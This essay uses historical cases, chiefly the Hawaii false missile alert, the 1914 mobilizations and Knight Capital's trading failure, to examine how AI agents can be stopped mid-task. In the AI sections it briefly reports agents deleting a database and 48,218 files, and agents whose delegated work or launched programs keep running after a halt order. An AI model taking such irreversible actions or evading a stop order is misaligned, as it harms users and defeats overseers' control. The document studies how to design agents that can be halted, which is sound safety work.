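# Plans that cannot be recalled: historical cases and the design and testing of AI agents that can be stopped mid-task

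## What makes a plan impossible to recall?

A plan becomes impossible to recall when the people who ordered it can no longer call it off before its remaining steps take effect. Well-known examples are the mobilizations of 1914, trading programs that acted faster than their owners could stop them, and retaliation systems that fire without further orders. AI agents that work through long tasks on their own raise the same problem.

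A false alarm in Hawaii is a small-scale example. On January 13, 2018, a warning officer at the state's emergency agency apparently mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a ballistic missile alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state. The alert went out at 8:07, according to the timeline Wiley (2018) set out for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*. At 8:08 the officer's own phone sounded, which was the first sign in the room that a live alert had reached the public. At 8:12 the agency sent a cancellation, which stopped further retransmission but did not remove the messages already on people's screens or give an all-clear. The agency issued a correction over the same alerting systems at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

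### Recall, revision and the commit point

A *plan* is a series of steps that people or machines carry out over time to reach a goal. *Recall* means calling off a plan already under way, so that none of its remaining steps take effect. *Revision* means changing the goal or remaining steps of a running plan without abandoning it. For example, a traveller might tell an assistant halfway through booking a trip to change the destination from Paris to Lyon.

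Each step has a *commit point*, after which whoever is carrying it out can no longer hold back its outside effect. For a letter, that point comes when it drops into the mailbox. For the Hawaii alert, it came almost as soon as the officer clicked "yes" in a confirmation box. McGinnis (2018) told the US Senate in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that the four nationwide wireless carriers passed the message on within seconds and that the system gives carriers no discretion to question an alert.

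People sometimes give up recall on purpose. *Precommitment* means fixing a future action now so that it will happen whatever one later learns or prefers. The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering toward them. He had himself bound to the mast so that he could not act on a change of mind. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) points out that he also put wax in the rowers' ears. This kept them from hearing any order to untie him.

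### Stopping the agent and stopping its plan

An AI *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or email. The model itself only writes text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the *harness*, the ordinary software around the model. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs any tools requested in the reply, returns the results and repeats until the work is done. It also determines what happens when the network drops or a person presses Stop. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and harness together, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The guide also distinguishes the record of what an agent wrote from the outcome, since an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. An agent's message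 that it has stopped may be wrong in the same way.

A *halt order* instructs a running agent to take no further action on its task. The agent may comply at once and its plan may still continue, because, as Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation*, it may already have delegated work to another agent, scheduled an action for later or launched a program that keeps running by itself. Stopping the agent can also trigger new actions. In Lu's example, a program starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, so the people shutting the agent down have to disable that task first. Similarly, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that when a remote service acknowledges a cancellation, it has accepted or attempted a change in the task's status, but the underlying work may still take effect.

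A plan can also stop while the agent keeps running. If a company withdraws an agent's access to the mail server, the agent may keep drafting newsletters but be unable to send them. This works only if the company blocks every way the agent could send them, because withdrawing one credential can leave others derived from it valid.

A plan can be impossible to recall for any of four reasons: nobody can undo its effects, the order to stop cannot arrive in time, whoever is carrying it out does not obey, or nobody has an alternative ready or the authority to stop it. More than one reason may apply in a single case, and all four applied in Hawaii's.

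### Effects that nobody can undo

Strictly speaking, recall applies only to the steps still to come. If the step that mattered has already passed its commit point, cancelling the remaining steps helps little unless someone can repair what that step did. How much can be repaired depends on the kind of action.

| Class of action | What it leaves behind | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | No change in the outside world | Looking up a train time |
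| Reversible | A change that a further action undoes exactly | Ticking a box on a form before submitting it |
| Compensable | A change with no exact undo, which a further action can make acceptable at a cost | Booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | A change that no action can undo or acceptably make up for | Deleting the only copy of a photograph |

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) adapts essentially these classes from database theory and proves that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits how flexibly the agent can change course. The checkbox comes from *Task-State Governance* (2026), a proposal for agents that operate ordinary screen interfaces.

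Actions are harder to classify than the table suggests. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classes any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message, because the readers may still know what it said. Which rule fits depends on the email, since a correction can repair a wrong meeting time but not the disclosure of a patient's medical record to a stranger. So the class depends on what an action does in its particular circumstances, and the tool's name is a poor guide to it. The class can also change with time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists a trade as partially reversible while its cancel window is open, and settlement as irreversible.

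Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for exact reversal: there is a full record of the earlier state; the agent, or whoever it acts for, can restore that state without anyone else's help; and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An agent can often meet all three when it works on a private file, but often cannot when it deals with other people's systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between sessions, attributes this to the agent not owning the things it has changed. Of the 435 works in that survey, 27 offer any rollback mechanism. A harness's undo function may restore only the agent's own state and, as *L3M* (2026) says of its own, "cannot recall what the world already saw".

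Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, then another person edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's mistake and the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A procedure that compared and merged the versions kept the later work, but when both edits fell on the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve. Whether closing a browser tab could be undone without losing text depended on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari, and none of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

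Waghmare and Sufi also drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. They rated 333 as having no outside effect and 115, more than half of the rest, as irreversible. I would not rely on the exact figures, and neither do they. When one of them reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe.

### Orders that arrive too late

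*Recall time* is the total time needed to notice an error, decide to stop, deliver the order and have it take effect. A simple model, which is bookkeeping and not a result from the literature, shows what it costs. Let an error become visible at time *e*, let recall take *R*, and let a step have its commit point at time *c*. Recall can save that step only if

*c* > *e* + *R*.

Suppose an agent sends one email every 2 seconds, starting at time 0, and that each email commits the moment it goes. The error is visible in the very first one, so *e* = 0. The person in charge takes 30 seconds to notice it and 10 to decide. The halt order takes 5 seconds to reach the agent and 5 more to take effect. Then

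*R* = 30 + 10 + 5 + 5 = 50 seconds.

By second 48, 25 emails have gone out. Another is due at second 50, exactly on the boundary, and also counts as lost under the condition. So about 25 emails go out after an error that was visible from the start, even though everyone acted reasonably fast and the agent obeyed.

Most of the emails go out before the error is noticed. A stop button that delivered its signal and took effect instantly would cut *R* to 40 seconds, but about 20 emails would still go out. Halving the time to notice the error would cut *R* to 35 seconds and let about 18 out. Delaying the commit point helps more than either change. If the mail program holds every message for 60 seconds before sending it, the first email commits at second 60 and recall can stop them all, provided that stopping the agent also empties the queue. The hold does not help if the error shows only in the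 recipients' replies, because it then delays the discovery as well.

Agents can act much faster than one step every 2 seconds. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, well under the 30 seconds that the example allows for noticing a problem. A developer quoted in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The only evidence for this is a Reddit post that has since disappeared. If the figures are right, the agent would have deleted about 23,000 files during a recall time of 50 seconds.

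A faster response would have made no difference for most phones in Hawaii. The alert had passed its commit point before anyone in the room could see the error, so even a recall time of zero would have come too late. According to the state's own inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the cancellation did keep the alert from going out again to phones that had missed it, for instance because they were switched off or on a plane.

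### People and machines that do not obey

An order to cancel can arrive in time and still fail because the person who receives it does not act. Oliveira found that when a colleague directed the officer who had sent the alert to cancel it, the officer "just sat there and didn't respond". Another employee took over the officer's mouse and sent the cancellation. Witnesses described confusion, not defiance, but either would delay a recall until someone else could reach the controls.

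An AI agent may fail to stop because of the model or because of the harness, the software around it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) distinguishes older research on whether an agent has an incentive to resist or manipulate its off-switch from its own question of whether the harness actually halts the agent's effects when a person intervenes. Even if the model complies with a stop request, the harness may let a parallel task finish. A well-built harness can block the next tool call of a model that doesn't comply, but it cannot stop work that no longer passes through it. The news outlet Rudaw quotes the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI as finding "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

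A plan can also be impossible to recall by design. Someone who wants to bind themselves in advance may choose a person or machine because it will carry out the plan even if they later change their mind and tell it to stop.

### No alternative and no authority

Sometimes the people in charge know about the error, have time to act and have staff who will follow orders, but have no alternative prepared. The Hawaii agency's checklist for a missile alert had 20 steps, but Oliveira found no procedure in it for a false alert. The agency could cancel an alert but had no prepared message to say that the alert was false. Its planning branch had seen the need for an "all clear" section but had not yet written it. Staff telephoned county officials and broadcasters, and the agency posted a notice on social media at 8:20. The governor shared the notice at 8:24 and later said he could not do so earlier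 because he did not know his Twitter password.

The agency also believed that it lacked the authority to issue the correction without first consulting the Federal Emergency Management Agency, a belief Oliveira found to be mistaken. Staff did not meet to discuss a corrective message until 8:27, and they reached the federal agency only on the second attempt. By Wiley's account, everyone on the call agreed after 45 seconds.

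The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a synthesis of research and practice in AI safety, lists a comparable hazard for AI agents, in which nobody can stop, pause or reverse a harmful action because no override mechanism exists or because the agent can get around it. The missing override resembles Hawaii's missing message, since in both cases the means of stopping had to be in place before the plan began.

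When several causes combine, removing one may change very little. In Oliveira's timeline, the cancellation came about a minute after the order to cancel, so a more responsive officer would have saved a minute at most. About 33 of the 38 minutes came after the cancellation, while the agency worked out what to send and whether it was allowed to send it. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, a notice from a public-safety telecommunications council, quotes the FCC's conclusion that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay. Hawaii's agency has since written a correction template, which shortens the wait for a correction. It also now requires two officers to validate every alert, which gives it a chance to catch an error before the commit point, while the alert can still be stopped without consequences.

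## Could the mobilizations of 1914 have been stopped?

Rulers twice stopped parts of the mobilizations. On 29 July 1914, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia withdrew an order for general mobilization before the telegraph office had sent it. On 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany halted a division about to occupy Luxembourg. Both recalls worked, but each ruler let the plan go ahead within a day. Neither had a worked-out alternative ready, much as Hawaii's agency had no message ready to say that its alert was false. Historians still disagree about how much the lack of an alternative mattered.

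The crisis began on 28 June, when an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and attacked it a month later. Russia backed Serbia, Germany backed Austria-Hungary, and France was Russia's ally.

### How a railway mobilization worked

Mobilization turned a peacetime army into a wartime one. When the order came by telegraph and poster, reservists left their work and reported to depots, where they collected uniforms, rifles and horses. The railways then carried the completed units to the frontier, a stage known as deployment. Men, guns, food and ammunition filled many trains, and a unit was ready to fight only when all its trains had reached the right place.

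HistoryNet, in a popular article on the German decision, puts one army corps (a formation of around 40,000 men) at 6,010 railcars in 280 trains. Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), in a passage that Chicago Boyz (2018) reprints, describes 11,000 trains running over set tracks at intervals of ten minutes. If both figures are right and a corps used a single line, it needed

280 × 10 = 2,800 minutes,

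or nearly 47 hours, to pass any one point. A train that broke down for an hour would hold up the six behind it, and the next corps on that line would start late too. Empty wagons had to come back for the next load, and each unloading platform had to be clear before another train drew in. Staff officers worked all this out in peacetime and replaced the plan every year.

Stopping such a movement takes much less preparation than changing it. A stationmaster can stop a train once he has an order and somewhere to put the train. Sending it to a different frontier requires a free track, an engine and crew for the new route, and platforms and food at the far end, while all the other trains need the same things. But a stopped army is half assembled, and its neighbours may continue mobilizing.

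### Why German mobilization led straight to an attack

Most armies could mobilize and then wait behind their own frontier. Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told the British ambassador that Russia could stay mobilized for months without going to war but Germany could not, according to The Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War*. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, and Russia would need longer to assemble its army. The German staff meant to defeat France in that interval, so each week the German army waited at the frontier would have used up part of its lead. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told his Austro-Hungarian counterpart that he counted on defeating France about six weeks after the fighting began, as Mental Floss recounts.

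The route made the start even more urgent, as Moltke explained in *Betrachtungen und Erinnerungen* (1914), a memoir he wrote two months after losing his command. His predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, had wanted to march through Belgium and the southern Netherlands. Moltke left the Netherlands out so as not to add the Dutch to Germany's enemies. The army's right wing then had to pass through the narrow gap between Aachen and the Dutch border, with the Belgian fortress of Liège beyond it. Moltke therefore planned to take Liège by surprise as early as possible, above all in the hope of capturing the railway from Aachen undamaged. He also had a division occupy Luxembourg on the first day of mobilization.

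The German plan thus reached a point of no return on foreign soil within hours of the order to mobilize, whereas in Russia and France mobilizing and attacking remained separate decisions.

The German staff also had a plan for deploying against Russia alone until Moltke dropped it in 1913. HistoryNet says he had an eastern plan as carefully prepared as the western one and hid this from the Kaiser, which is hard to reconcile with his decision to drop the plan. An old version may well have survived in the files, but nobody had updated it for the army and railways of 1914, and stationmasters could not have used a timetable more than a year out of date.

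Historians also disagree about what the "Schlieffen Plan" was. After the war, German writers described a complete plan for victory that Moltke had spoiled. Gerhard Ritter challenged this account in 1956, and from 1999 Terence Zuber argued that self-justifying writers had invented the plan in the 1920s. Later scholars mostly rejected Zuber's thesis, but the research it provoked showed that Schlieffen had been less dogmatic than his admirers claimed. Some of this will stay uncertain because the army destroyed its superseded plans and bombing in 1945 destroyed much of its archive. Hamilton, in *War Planning*, prefers to speak of a continual and often disorderly planning process, and notes that the Germans had no second step ready if the first one failed. These disputes don't change the fact that on 1 August the only current timetable sent most of the army west.

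### The Kaiser and Moltke on 1 August

At 5 p.m. Wilhelm ordered mobilization, with 2 August as the first day (*The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization*, 1914, in German History in Documents and Images).

Moltke was on his way back to the general staff when he was called back to the palace. By his account, he found the Kaiser and the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, delighted by a telegram from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London. Lichnowsky reported that the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was offering to keep France out of the war if Germany took no hostile action against it. The Kaiser concluded that the whole army could simply march east.

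Moltke told Kaiser Wilhelm that this was impossible. He said nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions, because the plan took a full year of laborious work and could not be changed once it was fixed. If Wilhelm insisted, Moltke said, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men with no food. Wilhelm answered, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer!" Moltke's uncle was the field marshal who had won Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870.

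Moltke also had objections that had nothing to do with trains. France was already mobilizing, so an army that marched into Russia would leave a mobilized France behind it. He did not see how Britain could hold France back even if it wanted to. He asked for the temporary handover of the French fortresses of Verdun and Toul as a guarantee, which the others rejected as a sign of distrust towards Britain. He thought the British proposal absurd. Because Moltke was defending his own conduct, his memoir is weak evidence that the army could not turn, but it is better evidence that he would not have wanted to turn it even if the timetable had allowed it.

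As a compromise, they agreed to complete the deployment as planned, after which the Kaiser could move as much of the army east as he liked. Germany replied to London that it accepted the offer but, for technical reasons, first had to complete its deployment on the French frontier. It would then leave France alone, provided France stayed quiet under British supervision.

Bethmann objected that occupying Luxembourg would threaten France and ruin the British offer, and Wilhelm had an aide telephone the 16th Division to stay out. The order came slightly too late for one company, which by Tuchman's account had crossed the border at about 7 p.m. and seized a railway station. Half an hour later a second party drove up and sent the company back, explaining that there had been a mistake.

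Late that evening King George V of Britain explained by telegram that there had been a misunderstanding. Wilhelm then told Moltke, "Now you can do what you want," according to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*. German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August.

Grey gave Parliament his explanation four weeks later (Hansard, 1914). He had heard that Lichnowsky, the German ambassador, was suggesting that Germany would stay neutral in a war between Russia and Austria, and would not attack France, if Britain stayed neutral and secured French neutrality. Grey had replied that he was sure Britain could arrange that. But Lichnowsky meant that France would stay neutral while Germany fought Russia. The halt order reached the troops and they obeyed it, but the offer that had prompted it did not exist. If Germany had turned its army east that night, it would have been relying on French neutrality, which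 France had never promised.

### Could the army have turned east?

General Hermann von Staab, head of the general staff's railway department, made the best-known challenge to Moltke's answer. Moltke had not asked him, and Staab learned of the conversation only after the war. HistoryNet reports that he took the answer as an insult to his department and published a book in 1925 to show that he could have moved a million men, in four armies, to the east in ten days. The department had practised rerouting trains every year to prepare for broken lines and changed strategic situations.

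Staab knew the railways better than Moltke did, but he was writing eleven years later to defend his department's reputation and had no way to test the schedule. Deploying a million men also means getting them food, ammunition and orders when they arrive. Still, Staab's claim shows that "it cannot be done" was too strong. Moltke himself weakened that statement when he offered to move troops east once the deployment was complete. At the end of August, in the middle of a campaign, he sent two corps and a cavalry division from the western front to East Prussia.

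The obstacles to the various choices open to Wilhelm that evening were of quite different kinds.

| Choice on the evening of 1 August | Main obstacle | Kind of obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the 16th Division out of Luxembourg | None, and Wilhelm did it by telephone | None |
| Deploy in the west but attack nobody | Germany would lose its lead over Russia, and the surprise attack on Liège | Unwanted |
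| Deploy in the west, then send much of the army east | Weeks of delay, with France mobilized | Unwanted, though Moltke offered it |
| Send most of the army east at once | No current timetable or supply arrangements | Unprepared |
| Have the whole army ready to fight in the east within two days | One corps alone would fill a railway line for about 47 hours | Physically impossible |

The railways could have managed all but the last of these, which Wilhelm had not asked for. He wanted the army to go east and had set no deadline. With an up-to-date eastern plan, he could have given a definite order, and Moltke would have had to base his objections on France rather than on the railways, though he might still have won the argument.

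### The Tsar's two changes of mind

Russia had begun military preparations much earlier. On 24 and 25 July its government approved wide measures short of mobilization, so that it could mobilize faster if necessary. It then had to choose between partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary alone, and general mobilization, which would prepare the army to fight Germany as well. Its generals disliked partial mobilization because they had no proper plan for it, and they warned that it would disrupt the railways and obstruct a general mobilization later.

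On 29 July Nicholas approved general mobilization. That evening General Dobrorolsky, head of the army's mobilization section, was at the central telegraph office in St Petersburg, ready to have the clerks send the signed order. Nicholas changed his mind after receiving a conciliatory telegram from Wilhelm, and a telephone call stopped Dobrorolsky before the order went out. The army ordered a partial mobilization instead.

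This recall worked because the Tsar's decision and one telephone call together took less time than remained before the commit point, when the clerks would send the telegrams. If they had already sent them, he would have needed a second set to overtake the first, and officials across the empire would have had to work out which to believe.

On the afternoon of 30 July the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, pressed Tsar Nicholas to reverse himself again. Nicholas resisted, saying that he did not want the moral responsibility for sending thousands of men to their deaths. When he gave way, Sazonov telephoned the chief of staff, told him to give his orders and added that he could now smash his telephone. Whether or not anyone broke a telephone, Sazonov was proposing a precommitment. He wanted to keep the Tsar from changing his mind a third time by removing the means of recall that had worked the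 night before.

The next day Nicholas told Wilhelm by telegram that it was technically impossible to stop Russia's preparations. Moltke gave Wilhelm much the same answer a day later. The Russian order had passed its commit point by then, so stopping it, though physically possible, would have caused confusion and lost Russia its head start.

### How each plan shortened the time to reconsider

Russia began preparing early because its mobilization was slow. Germany's plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready, so each day of Russian preparation left Germany one day less to wait before acting. In Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues' *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a debate among historians, Marc Trachtenberg argues that the Russians understood this. They tried to get as far as they could in secret, and on 29 July Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no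 steps against Germany.

The Germans found out anyway. In a memorandum to Bethmann dated 29 July, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914), Moltke pressed for mobilization and warned that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day. Joseph Joffre, chief of the French general staff, similarly warned on 31 July that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for every 24 hours of delay (Herwig, *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, 2011).

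Diplomacy could not speed up to match the mobilizations. Clerks had to encode, send and decode each telegram, and ministers had to meet before they could answer it. At 3 a.m. on 30 July, after news of Russia's partial mobilization, Bethmann demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. Grey was by then offering to secure satisfaction for Austria-Hungary. On 31 July he promised the Germans that if they made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia refused it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences, but Russia had already ordered general mobilization.

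Beliefs about war added to the hurry. Van Evera argues that Europeans increasingly expected attackers to win and wars to be short, although rifles, machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened defenders. A government that expects the first attacker to win has good reason to fear a day's delay. The same timetables would have been less dangerous if governments had recognized the defenders' advantage, because a government could then have let its rival start first and still expected to hold its ground.

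### Did the timetables cause the war?

A. J. P. Taylor gave the strongest version of the claim that the mobilizations could not be stopped. In 1963 he wrote that the war had been "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", and he developed the idea in *War by Timetable* (1969). He had real evidence, since two monarchs tried to hold back and were both told that the technical arrangements made this impossible. Germany's arrangements included an attack on neutral countries, so mobilizing there meant war in practice, even though it looked like a precaution.

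Herwig calls the timetable argument "specious" because in each capital a group of about a dozen people or fewer chose war after weighing their options, and the generals' pleas for mobilization failed until the politicians had made that choice. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff had urged war for years without getting it. This is a good argument against the view that the railways started the war by themselves, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that the plans limited what the politicians could choose. Herwig himself notes that Nicholas and Wilhelm both refused before their advisers persuaded them, and on 1 August Moltke's chief argument was the timetable.

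Much depends on whether the leaders knew what mobilization meant. If they ordered it as a warning and were surprised by the result, Taylor is largely right. Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* describes a mistaken belief that Germany, like Russia, could mobilize without going to war at once. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, Trachtenberg argued instead that the leaders understood well enough that a Russian general mobilization would bring war, so they took a known risk and did not lose control. The secrecy of Russia's early measures supports him, since a government that sees no danger in a step has less reason to hide it. Even so, the leaders could have expected Germany to respond quickly without knowing about Liège.

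By 2017 Trachtenberg conceded much to Taylor's side. He calls it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilization cut short a political process that might have produced a settlement. But he adds, in his essay for Jervis and colleagues, that the process had started only because the military measures made war seem likely. Germany had assumed that Russia was bluffing, and Bethmann changed course when the partial mobilization suggested otherwise. Without the mobilizations, there might have been more time for talks but less interest in holding them. Dale Copeland, replying in the same debate, thinks the order of the mobilizations is a distraction because he believes Germany's leaders preferred a continental war to a negotiated settlement. If he is right, they would not have used extra time to recall the mobilizations.

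*Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1986) examines how military routines can contribute to war in general. Looking back on his later study of the July crisis, Levy concludes that leaders had some room to manoeuvre, but not much, and that they had less as the crisis went on. He attributes this to alliances, interests and domestic problems as well as military arrangements, and thinks war was already likely when the archduke died.

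David Stevenson's *War by Timetable?* (1999) examines the years before 1914, when the powers competed to build railways to their frontiers. France lent Russia money for lines that would bring its army west faster, and each improvement threatened to shorten the time the German plan allowed before Russia was ready to fight. German leaders feared that within about three years Russia would be too strong and mobilize too quickly for the plan to work. This fear gave them a reason to prefer war in 1914 to war later, and an order halting mobilization on 1 August could not have removed it.

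Taylor's thesis therefore fits the last few days better than the crisis as a whole. The plans made waiting risky and left no other deployment ready, but Germany's leaders also held to their course when offered more time. On 4 August, with German troops already in Belgium, the British ambassador, Goschen, asked Jagow to reconsider before an ultimatum expired at midnight. Goschen reported in *Sir E. Goschen's Dispatch* that Jagow said his answer would be the same even if he had another 24 hours or more.

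## Why could firms not stop their own automated trading orders?

A trading program can complete thousands of trades before anyone can react, whereas in 1914 a telephone call could stop a division because the message travelled faster than the troops. When the brokers Knight Capital and Citigroup lost control of their orders, staff had to find the fault and stop it by hand because neither firm had set a limit that would have stopped the whole run automatically.

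A firm trades by sending an exchange an *order*, an offer to buy or sell a number of shares. It can cancel the order until another trader accepts it. At that moment, called execution, the trade is complete and the firm owes the shares or the money. Execution is therefore the commit point. An order at the going price usually executes within a fraction of a second.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

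Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what went wrong there in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

A Knight program called SMARS took each customer's order (the "parent" order) and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold enough. An old SMARS function, Power Peg, had used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, if Power Peg was activated, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

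In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, due to open on 1 August. Its programmers reused a yes-or-no flag on orders. "Yes" had previously switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the code meant to replace it. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

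At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The error was therefore visible almost an hour and a half before the first bad trade, leaving ample time to recall the new setup.

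When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not send that information to SMARS. SMARS sent millions of child orders for 212 parent orders over about 45 minutes. More than 4 million of the child orders resulted in trades, roughly 19,000 for each parent order.

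Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. The positions were in an account that also collected leftover positions from other systems, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or give automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading.

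The team made things worse when it tried to fix the problem by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Going back to the previous version is a sensible first response when a fault appears just after an update, but here the previous version contained the fault. Incoming orders still carried the "yes" flag, which activated Power Peg on those servers too once the new code was gone. To go back safely, Knight would have had to stop sending the flag as well.

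Knight could have stopped the orders by disconnecting SMARS from the market, without first diagnosing the fault. This would also have interrupted ordinary customers' orders, since SMARS handled at least 1% of all US share trading, so someone needed the authority to accept that disruption. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned and had given its technologists no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

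### What each minute cost Knight

Knight lost more than $460 million. Spread over the 45 minutes, that is

$460 million ÷ 45 ≈ $10.2 million per minute,

or about $170,000 per second. The true rate varied. It probably rose after the failed repair, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares.

Even a very loose automatic limit could have prevented most of the damage. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. Together, these positions grew by an average of $2.5 million per second. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, which it would have passed in under a second at that rate, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. If positions and losses had grown at their average rates, a $200 million limit connected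 to SMARS would have stopped the trading after about 80 seconds, with a loss of about $14 million.

Knight already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group. It had also received a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

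### The crash of 6 May 2010

A program can also do damage while working as its owner intended. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, released joint findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists them, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary.

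At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was meant to protect the company against a fall in shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but MarketWatch notes that many people blamed Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished. In an earlier large sale, the company had used manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

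The rule created a feedback loop because trading volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy and keep an asset. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program's sales settle at *s* contracts a minute, then

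*s* = 0.09 × (10,000 + *ks*), so *s* = 900 ÷ (1 − 0.09*k*).

With no resales (*k* = 1), the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. With *k* = 5 it sells about 1,640, and with *k* = 10 it sells 9,000. Above about *k* = 11, sales keep growing indefinitely. The real market was more complicated, but in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell 1.7% over roughly the same period.

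At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete a trade (IFM, 2011). Some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The timing suggests the pause helped, though one episode cannot show that prices would have kept falling without it.

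The five-second pause did not stop the sell program, which ran until about 2:51. The regulators mention no attempt by the fund company to cancel the program, and the pause would hardly have given it enough time to decide to do so. The pause worked by giving other traders and their programs time to respond.

Trading in many individual shares broke down at about the same time. The sudden fall triggered automatic stops at the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell. Some of these firms then reduced their trading and a significant number withdrew, partly because they feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Each stop protected the firm that had installed it, but so many firms stopped together that few buyers were left. Some sell orders were then filled at placeholder bids of a penny, which nobody had expected to trade at.

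### How much did the sell program cause?

FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the regulators' early inquiries had already picked out one firm that sold but did not buy between 2:32 and 2:51. Waddell & Reed said in May that it had not intentionally disrupted the markets, according to MarketWatch, but the program's effect does not depend on anyone's intent. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, when the E-Mini reached its low. It sold the other 40,000, more than half the total, after that, so those sales cannot have caused the E-Mini's fall.

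Among traders who were changing their holdings for longer than a few minutes, sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, and buyers bought about 50,000. Without the program's first 35,000, the other sellers would have sold roughly 45,000, fewer than the buyers bought. This suggests that the program was large enough to matter, although it assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way, which is doubtful when prices were changing so fast.

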